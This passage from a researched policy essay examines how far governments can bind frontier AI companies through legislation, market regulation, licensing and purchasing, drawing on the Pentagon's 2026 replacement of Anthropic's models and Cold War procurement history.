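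The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July with four co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws would make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The July bill limited the override to new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

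The other two proposals date from the first days of December. Representatives Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and the next day Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals.

| Power of a Cold War buyer | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
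|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The government could block a dangerous model | Every advanced model would need approval | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| Inspectors inside the firm | Independent organisations would check models | Independent organisations would check models | Government evaluators would work inside the company |
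| Limits on design or pace | No binding federal safety standards | Through the decision to grant or refuse approval | Safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and minimum levels of human oversight |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the Pentagon's right to accept or reject a finished product. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Its weakness may be that a company needs approval only to release a model. The company could delay applying and use a powerful model internally, including for research on the next one. The draft SAFE AI Act avoids this by having evaluators also test models before internal deployment.

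Those evaluators resemble the officers whom the armed services stationed in aircraft factories, except that they would see models the government might never buy. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. That power goes further than the Pentagon's, since the Air Force could decide how fast the SAGE computers should improve but not how fast IBM improved the machines it sold to banks.

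The SAFE AI Act draft would almost reverse the Cold War approach to liability. The Pentagon usually bore the risk of the designs it chose, and the Supreme Court's *Boyle* decision protected a supplier that had followed government specifications. Under the draft, the government would set the standards, but developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer whose model had passed the government's tests might well claim protection like that in *Boyle*. Anthropic's framework opposes such a defence under state law, stating that compliance with federal rules should not confer immunity or even a presumption against liability.

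As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three proposals concern checking and restraining models, and none would let officials order a capability that nobody had built. To get such a capability, the government would still need to find a willing supplier and pay it.

A statute also needs penalties large enough to matter. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have fined a developer $1 million for each violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. In the test from the first section, such a fine adds almost nothing to h, the state's leverage beyond its purchases. The power to suspend a model adds a great deal, because it puts the revenue from every customer at risk. Anthropic's framework would let penalties rise with a company's worldwide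 revenue, so they would not become trivial as the company grows.

### Europe governs access to its market

States can already bind AI companies without buying anything from them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has gone further, although its member states buy only a small part of what American AI companies sell.

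Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested a model, give other companies the information they need to use it in their own products, adopt a copyright compliance policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold Anthropic later proposed, poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

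Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a year of sales at Anthropic's latest quarterly rate could be fined up to about $2 billion, far more than the Pentagon's July 2025 agreement was worth. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

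The threshold formula from the first section helps explain why regulating a market can give a state more leverage than a purchasing budget. Suppose a company makes a fifth of its sales in Europe and earns the same margin everywhere. If a European demand forced it to change every copy of its model, it would do better to leave Europe only if the change drove away more than a quarter of its sales elsewhere (0.2 / 0.8). The corresponding figure for the Pentagon agreement was about 0.15 per cent. The one-fifth is only an illustration, but a regulator's threshold can be higher because it reflects the purchases of everyone in its territory.

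Companies also cannot escape a legal duty by refusing to agree to it. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, but its legal duties stayed the same. By contrast, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials could not enforce them and had to look for another form of pressure.

The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it sets very few limits on what a government may do with its own copy. The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

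### China licenses what the public can use

China has more direct control over what models are allowed to produce. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, officials review major chatbots before their public launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and ensure that it refused at least 95 per cent of those that testers sampled.

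American officials have found it hard to obtain this kind of limit on a model's behaviour through contracts. The Chinese state does not need to be a customer, because a company cannot lawfully offer such a service to the Chinese public without approval. The rules exempt services that the public in mainland China cannot use, so a laboratory may still develop a model that it does not offer there.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would therefore settle in advance whether a foreigner who uses a model remotely has received an export, the question that made Commerce's letter to Anthropic so doubtful. It would also exempt technology already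 public through open-source releases.

The EU is a more convincing test than China of whether a state can govern a firm without buying from it. The Chinese state licenses technology companies, but it also finances them, holds shares in some and buys their products, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence comes from licensing. The EU has few such ties to the American companies it regulates.

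### Slow laws and scarce inspectors

Critics of legislation can point out that a Pentagon official could change a specification in weeks, while a legislature may take years to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only 18 months after enactment, which is longer than the year in which Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. Even if the draft became law in January 2027, it would not fully apply until the summer of 2028.

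*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the Act's sponsors turned their discussion draft into a bill in only seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one. A better answer to concerns about speed is that Congress doesn't have to write the technical details itself. It can pass a general duty once and let an agency update the standards, and it can give officials temporary powers in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act draft would do both, including by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

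The agency would need people who understand the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the federal testing before release proposed by OpenAI "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the centre would have to keep up with every new frontier model. A regulator with too few staff would have to delay releases or approve models it had hardly examined.

Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the policy organisation Fathom, thinks independent verifiers can solve this. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, he argued that attempts to write perfect rules would fail and that a competitive market of verifiers could keep pace. But companies may look for the most lenient verifier, especially if they are paying. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its framework and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It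 also accepts that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

Government testing could be easier than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. The Air Force also lacked the expertise to design SAGE, and got it by paying for Lincoln Laboratory and later MITRE. Congress would still have to provide money as well as legal authority, and CAISI would compete for staff with the companies it inspected.

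### Rules written by the regulated

AI companies have a strong interest in the details of any law, and they know far more about the technology than most legislators. When Amodei called for government power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework weaken that accusation, since they would exempt smaller competitors.

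The more serious worry is that companies will support a weak law to avoid a stronger one. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft left out automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework. It would also have overridden some state laws.

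Anthropic said the draft bill represented the proposals it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop. If he is right, a statute could reduce the state's leverage by replacing broad, untested powers with narrow ones that a company's lawyers could plan around.

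The December proposals suggest that companies had not taken control of the process. All three leave stronger state laws in place, and the SAFE AI Act draft would give officials powers over the pace of research, which Anthropic had not requested in its framework. Other parts of the industry have opposed much milder measures. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act could expose companies' trade secrets. Sponsors may still weaken their bills to win votes, especially from Republicans.

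### When a company keeps its product back

A company that dislikes a country's rules may decide not to sell there. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about data protection rather than the AI Act, but European customers still went without the models. A regulator may therefore have to choose between relaxing a rule and leaving local businesses with worse tools than their foreign competitors.

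The risk is smaller for a country whose market is too large to abandon. It is smaller still for the United States, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, staff and data centres. An American developer that stopped selling at home would lose many of its customers and remain subject to American law. It could try to move abroad, but it would need enough computing power there, and the US government controls exports of the most advanced chips.

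American law would have less effect on models that foreign companies release as open weights, because nobody could recall the copies already in use. Congress could forbid American businesses to use a foreign model that had not passed federal tests, but it could not make the developer admit inspectors or slow its research.

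## The view that the state now depends on the firms

Regulators and purchasing officials both have little leverage over a company the state cannot do without. Some writers think the US armed forces are close to depending on AI companies in this way. They argue that a few companies have a capability the government wants and cannot build itself, so the companies can set conditions, and a threat to stop buying would mainly hurt the government. In the test set out earlier, k, the state's own loss from carrying out its threat, would be so large that a supplier could safely ignore it.

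Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that the Pentagon used to build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production, whereas frontier AI comes from private firms with global shareholders and their own policies. Toh and Mullins blame the state's dependence on a decades-long shift towards private suppliers of military technology. They see the Anthropic dispute as another reminder of how much Silicon Valley shapes the conduct of war. Flint, the advocate of customer control, wrote in the Washington Examiner that when the government does not control its own systems, taxpayers are "funding someone else's leverage".

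Some of what officials said and did supports these writers. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting where he threatened Anthropic, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that the armed forces used Claude in the conflict with Iran and kept using it after the ban. An internal memo let units apply to keep Anthropic's tools for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This exception suggests that officials were not sure they could replace every use.

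### How far the Pentagon got in replacing Claude

The same memo, dated 6 March 2026, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported. That made the deadline 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because a judge had suspended that designation a week earlier. The judge had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

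On 15 June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the share had reached about 90 per cent by 10 September, that all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

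The two percentages are hard to compare because the June statement covered AI workflows in general, while Michael was discussing classified systems, and neither came with a count of what remained. His forecast also does not establish that the Pentagon finished on time. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they link to as evidence that it was struggling date from March, when the work had barely begun. The Pentagon had little legal reason to stop the replacement, since a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

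If Michael's figure is roughly right, the Pentagon replaced most of its leading AI supplier's work in just over six months, whereas replacing the maker of the F-22 would have taken years. This case does not fit the strong form of the dependence argument, in which the state depends on the firms too much to carry out its threat.

### What the switch cost

*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, cites a source close to Palantir who said it was simple to take one model out and install another. Reworking what people had built around Claude took longer. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, where prompts and automated workflows relied on Anthropic's coding tool, according to Air Force Times. Some developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and staff went back to doing some tasks by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change in the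 hope that the two sides would settle.

The total cost is unknown. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, called it substantial but gave no figure. Companies such as Palantir bore part of it directly, although contractors may recover such costs by charging the Pentagon more later. Trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

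Saunders also expected certification of a replacement system to take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more optimistic in March. He thought it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Maven had changed over well before September, so either Saunders's estimate was too high for at least one major system or officials shortened the checks. Hegseth's January strategy had listed certification among the obstacles to eliminate, so the Pentagon may have moved faster by testing less.

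Accounts of the models' performance vary by source and date. In March an IT contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Six months later Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had written the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation, so he had strong reason to praise the switch, but the competing models had also improved.

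Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours' work on government systems. The official blamed the government's software for the difference. GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email, and adding Claude to the portal would not by itself change that.

The Pentagon may have been lucky in its timing. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude ran on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Replacing a model would be harder once it ran long tasks by itself and other systems relied on the results. Kahn also worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might keep checking for those while the new model made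 different ones.

### The appeal of the next model

Mythos is stronger evidence for the dependence argument. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April for defensive cybersecurity work, five days after the second removal memo. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials on 17 April. Around the same time, according to press reports cited by the District Court, NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so the department was apparently installing Anthropic's newest model while still removing its older ones.

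The court found in August that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings, and treated this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The talks also suggest that the state found a new capability harder to give up than an installed product. Several companies could replace Claude as a tool for summarising intelligence, but officials evidently thought Mythos offered something worth having, even from a company they had banned.

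Agencies' demand for Anthropic's model did not stop the government from acting against the company. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that agencies were eager for the model but had no instructions on using it. Two days later, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for every customer. An agency that wants a product may have no influence over the department that decides to restrict it, so the state can act as if it does not depend on a firm even when some of its agencies do.

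This kind of dependence lasts until a competitor catches up, and it can return whenever one company pulls ahead. Michael said the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week. If so, each period of dependence may be short, but a cybersecurity agency could still suffer badly if it went a few months without a model that finds serious software flaws.

### Several suppliers

Michael said the Pentagon had been mistaken to rely on a single model, whether or not doing so had led to a dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. His first remedy was to use several models. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

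Having several AI suppliers is much cheaper than having several makers of the same weapon. The second F-35 engine that Gates opposed in 2010 would have cost billions before any competition could begin. With AI, the second and third suppliers already exist, because investors and commercial customers paid for their development. The Pentagon still has to approve each model, connect it to its systems and train people to use it. But the large civilian market that makes the Pentagon a minor customer also gives it other suppliers to choose from. In the earlier test, this market lowers both g (the supplier's profit from the state) and k.

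The differences in capability between the main suppliers' models seem manageable for much of the current work. Michael said the models had different strengths depending on the mission. A unit that needs quick answers might prefer Grok even if another model reasons better, and it can switch when a new version appears.

The Pentagon's choice of suppliers depends on the structure of the industry. In a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Foster and Arnold ask how breaking up the largest American technology companies would affect the Pentagon's access to AI. They identify three channels. The first is innovation. Large companies control much of the data, computing power and talent, so breaking them up might slow progress, but it might also produce smaller firms that pay more attention to military needs. The second is acquisition, since smaller firms may find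 it harder to enter defence work or may be more drawn to international markets. The third is containment, or keeping the technology from adversaries, which depends partly on how well each company protects itself against hackers.

Foster and Arnold set out these questions without trying to answer them, and their paper predates the current frontier models. The events of 2026 offer some evidence on acquisition. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors started calling small defence AI companies after Anthropic's removal. But Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance, a delay that a start-up might not survive. And if a small company builds its product around another firm's frontier model, the Pentagon gains a new contractor but still depends on that firm. A market with many defence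 AI vendors could therefore offer much less choice than it seems to.

### Conditions that every supplier shares

Rival suppliers keep the state from depending on any one firm, but switching between them doesn't help it avoid terms that all of them share. If Anthropic alone refuses a use, the Pentagon can go to OpenAI, Google or xAI. But it can't credibly threaten to buy elsewhere if every company with a good enough model refuses.

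This can happen without a secret agreement between the companies. They recruit from the same pool of researchers and sell to many of the same customers, so they face similar pressures. OpenAI apparently added its ban on domestic surveillance because staff and the public complained, and the ban moved its terms closer to one of the two conditions over which Anthropic had lost the work.

Suppose each of four suppliers has an even chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is one in 16. If they all respond to the same employees and customers, that chance could be close to one in two, and adding a fifth supplier of the same kind would barely reduce it. A single company with different owners and priorities might reduce it more, provided its model is good enough for the job. This is why xAI's apparent willingness to accept whatever the government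 wanted was so useful to the Pentagon.

Whatever their usage policies, all these companies design their models mainly for the commercial market and decide when to replace them. The models are also hard to inspect. Government lawyers conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so changing supplier does little to help officials predict how a model will behave.

The Pentagon escaped two written restrictions by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI, but its new supplier may have more practical ability to block a use. The District Court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, enforce its usage policy by technical means, or change or shut down a model once it was in place. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its models on cloud servers and runs its own safety checks.

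### Owning the model

"Sovereign AI" is meant to free the state from such conditions, though its supporters do not always use the term to mean state ownership. Flint uses it to mean customer control of data, infrastructure and use. He proposes that federal purchasing standards require vendors to offer this control for any AI that handles sensitive data or critical infrastructure. Agencies would have to show that they, not the vendor, "hold the operational keys". He recommends the AI company Cohere as a model for the industry.

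Anthropic's military product already came close on the first two points, since the company could neither read the prompts nor reach the deployed model. The dispute was about the third, control over use. A contract that settled this in advance would have helped the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would still have relied on Anthropic for the next model, just as a buyer of a Cohere system would rely on Cohere. Customer control keeps a government from losing a model it has already installed, which is useful in a war, but it doesn't provide a replacement when that model becomes obsolete.

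Open-weight models reduce the state's dependence further, because a government with its own copy needs no vendor's permission to run it. The best ones trail the leading closed models by some months and come mainly from China. A model several months old may be adequate for translating documents or searching records, but it may not be for finding flaws in software before an enemy does. The weights are usually free to download, but the government would have to pay for the computers, the staff and its own security tests.

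A government laboratory could in principle end the state's dependence on AI developers. Government laboratories are probably far behind the developers at present, since none of the replacements that officials named for Claude came from one. Developing a frontier model would also be expensive. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply that it spent about $17.5 billion in three months, and OpenAI's adjusted operating margin implies about $21 billion. Much of this spending pays for running models for commercial customers, which a government laboratory would not have to do on nearly the same scale, so developing a frontier model should cost considerably less. Even so, the four Pentagon agreements of July 2025, worth up to $800 million in total over two years, would cover only about four days of Anthropic's spending.

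The Air Force paid for Lincoln Laboratory because no company sold what it needed. Several companies now sell suitable models, so Congress would be paying billions of dollars mainly for independence from them. A cheaper option is for a government laboratory to train an open-weight model further for military work. The state would then have some say over the model's design as well as its use, but it would start months behind the companies and still have to buy chips from private suppliers.

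## Whether firms comply less as the government's share of sales falls

If a firm's compliance depended on the government's share of its sales, firms that sell little to the government would refuse its demands more often. People who want legislation mostly assume that they do. People who trust contracts expect even a small buyer to succeed if its demands are easy to meet. The evidence includes research comparing firms that depended on the government to different degrees, and several markets in which the government's share fell while it kept making demands.

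### What studies of firms found

Gerald Salancik, an organisation theorist, tested this idea directly in a 1979 study in the *Academy of Management Journal*. Federal rules required American defence contractors to offer women equal opportunities. Salancik compared contractors' answers to inquiries about hiring women with how much each firm depended on sales to the government. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, reported a strong correlation, with more dependent contractors giving more positive replies.

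Contractors were a good choice because they all had much the same legal duty and differed in how much business they could lose. But every firm in the sample sold to the Pentagon, so the correlation is weak evidence about a company like Anthropic, whose Pentagon agreement came to about 0.15 per cent of its sales. Dependent firms may also have faced more inspections, in which case they probably had staff and standard letters ready for such inquiries.

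Salancik measured what firms wrote to women, not how many they hired, and a friendly letter takes very little effort. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the research that followed Pfeffer and Salancik's book, points out that outsiders often have trouble judging whether an organisation has met a demand, and that managers can create the impression that it has.

The book also covers a study in which Israeli managers said how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area their government had created. Managers whose firms sold a larger share of their output to the government were willing to give up more. Investing in the area would cost a firm more than answering a letter, but the managers were only stating an intention.

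Hiring records provide firmer evidence of what contractors did. Between 1974 and 1980, the share of jobs held by women and minorities rose more at federal contractors' workplaces than at other firms'. From 1973 to 2003, the main beneficiaries were black and Native American men and women, so the encouraging letters of the 1970s may not have led to many extra jobs for women in general. Much of the change came within four years of a firm winning a contract, and it lasted after the firm stopped being a contractor.

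These firms kept their gains even after they had no government business to lose. A likely reason is that most of the cost of complying comes at the start, when a company changes how it recruits. Contractors' gains also slowed after the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration enforced the rules less strictly, although the government was still buying from them. Both findings suggest that compliance depended on more than the government's share of a firm's sales. However, they compare contractors with other firms, so they cannot show whether a customer with 40 per cent of a firm's sales gets more compliance than one with 4 per cent.

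A similar pattern appears among private customers. *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion*, a study of elite law firms and their publicly traded clients, found that the firms promoted more women to partner when women held leading positions at their clients. The effect was stronger at law firms with few clients, as one would expect if each client's business gave it bargaining power.

Nienhüser concludes that the evidence supports resource dependence theory, the idea that organisations tend to comply with whoever controls what they need. But the theory is about critical resources, which an organisation cannot function without. These may be a very small part of its budget, so a customer's share of a firm's sales can fail to show whether that customer controls one.

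### Integrated circuits

The early chip market is the clearest case of a falling share, because yearly figures exist. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, and in the early 1960s it was too expensive for most civilian products. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) cites the researcher Anna Slomovic, who credits two government decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use circuits from Fairchild, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile. The online history History of Computer Communications gives yearly totals for the whole market, and subtracting the government's purchases leaves those of everyone else:

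| Year | Bought by the federal government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

FedTech also repeats a claim that NASA alone was buying 60 per cent of American output by the mid-1960s. If that is a share of dollar value in 1965, it leaves only 12 per cent for Minuteman and every other government programme, which seems too little.

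The government's purchases grew every year, to almost 29 times their 1962 level, while its share of sales fell by nearly two-thirds. Other customers' purchases grew about ninefold between 1965 and 1968. The Pentagon and NASA lost their dominance because they had helped create a product that many others wanted, and higher production lowered its price, which brought in still more civilian buyers.

The threshold formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much other business the industry would have given up to keep the government as a customer, if it had been one firm earning the same margin on all its sales. In 1966 it would have done better to lose every other customer than to lose the government. By 1968 it would have refused any government demand that drove away more than 59 per cent of its other business. By the late 1970s, when the government's share was roughly a tenth,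 the threshold was about 11 per cent.

While the government dominated the market, it got the chips it wanted by paying well for them. According to American Affairs, the Pentagon subsidised research into better performance and reliability, then paid "breathtakingly high prices" for chips that met its goals. Later, manufacturers could earn more by selling to makers of calculators and computers, who cared about price and didn't need circuits that could survive a missile launch.

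The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which ran from 1980 to 1990. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) describes it as the largest government-funded semiconductor research effort of the decade, begun as commercial development was starting to outpace the government's. *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices, 1992) gives its cost as a billion dollars.

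When a buyer's orders are too small to make its demands worth meeting, it can pay the firms' cost of complying, as happened under VHSIC. Companies that would not have redesigned their chips for a buyer with a tenth of the market would do so under a research contract, and they could keep the military work separate from their commercial products.

The results are harder to judge. The VHSIC Program Office, which ran the programme, called it a success in its final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), and wrote that the new technology had steadily found its way into both weapons and commercial industry. But the office was assessing its own work, and some of the progress would have happened without the programme. The first phase aimed at circuit features 1.25 micrometres wide, and by 1989 Intel was selling the 486, a commercial processor with features of about one micrometre. The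 second phase aimed at half a micrometre, which was still ahead of the commercial market when the programme ended.

The Pentagon did not try to win back its old share of sales. In 1987 it began another programme, MIMIC, for chips made of materials such as gallium arsenide, which suit radar and radio equipment. According to the Potomac Institute, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also became the main government funder of SEMATECH, a consortium that worked on American chip manufacturing generally. The economist Mowery writes that federal spending, much of it for defence, built up university research in semiconductors and computing and trained many of the people who worked in both fields. As a sponsor, the state thus kept some influence over the direction of the technology, but this did not give officials a say in what Intel sold to other customers.

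### Computer security ratings

In the 1950s the SAGE programme brought in most of IBM's computing revenue. By 1970 the Pentagon was buying computers from a large commercial industry, and several people could now use one machine at once. The Air Force wanted to keep classified data on machines that people without a security clearance could also use, a need few other customers shared.

Lipner (2015), who worked on the problem in the early 1970s, describes what followed in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. In 1972 an expert panel proposed a research programme and estimated that not having secure shared computers cost $100 million a year. The panel assumed that the government would finish the research, ask for bids and receive suitable machines, as it did with aircraft. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's report did not mention a commercial industry that treated the government's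 wishes as only one input to its plans. Some senior Air Force officials thought that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and by 1976 the money for the main project had run out.

In the late 1970s the Pentagon changed its approach. It would publish criteria, rate the products that companies already sold, and let its own purchasing create demand for the better ones. Companies disliked this less than building machines to a government specification. The criteria appeared in 1983 in a volume that everyone called the Orange Book. The ratings that mattered most were these:

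- C2 required a system to let users decide who could open their files, to record what users did, and to make sure that a new file did not contain remnants of somebody else's deleted data.
- B1 added mandatory controls, which attach a classification label to each file and stop a program from copying secret material into a file that less-cleared people can read, whatever the user wants.
- B2, B3 and A1 required mandatory controls in a system that its makers had designed for security more rigorously, up to formal mathematical verification of the design at A1.

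Officials expected companies to get their existing products rated C2 and then move up as the market grew. They called B1 "training wheels". The National Computer Security Center, the National Security Agency's evaluation office, completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, but only 15 were at B2 or above. Some of those 15 were repeat evaluations of a single product, so fewer than 15 products were rated that highly. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher, and both had grown out of projects the Pentagon had helped fund.

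The companies' decisions in these years suggest they weighed the cost of the higher ratings against a small market. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

A single required feature could be enough to keep a company from seeking a C2 rating. IBM's engineers believed that clearing old data from reused storage would slow its RACF security product too much, and RACF received the lower C1 rating in 1984. A competing product, ACF2, included the feature and got C2 at about the same time. The two companies faced the same buyer, with the same share of the market, but made different choices because they judged the burden of adding the feature differently.

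The evaluators raised the cost further. The Orange Book required little documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents. Companies hired people to write these for the evaluators, and the engineers building the product did not use them. Companies also complained that officials kept reinterpreting the criteria during evaluations, through an opaque and one-sided process.

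The office eventually shifted its attention to the cheaper rating. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks this worked. Most companies submitted their standard operating systems, so every customer got the C2 features, and government buyers could soon hardly find a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. But companies responded more slowly than the slogan called for, and 46 of the 76 evaluations at all levels came after 1992.

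Lipner concludes that the government "did not represent a sufficient market" for the higher ratings to change fundamentally how companies built products. He also describes a government that did not much want the products it was asking for. In trials at the Naval Research Laboratory, a message system with mandatory controls proved almost unusable, and agencies bought few highly rated machines. A company that had worked for years to reach A1 could not rely even on the government for orders. A larger government share of the market would not have solved this problem as long as the government's own staff preferred ordinary computers.

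Meeting the standard also improved security less than its designers had hoped. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and products that had passed an evaluation resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme that succeeded the Orange Book dropped broad evaluations of operating systems as not worth their cost.

### The Ada rule

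The Pentagon also tried to decide which programming language its suppliers used. In the 1970s its contractors were writing software in several hundred languages, which made programs expensive to maintain once the original programmers had left. The department sponsored the design of a single new language, Ada, adopted it as a standard in 1983, and made it mandatory for most new military software in 1987. Congress passed a similar requirement a few years later, with an exception for cases where Ada would not be cost-effective.

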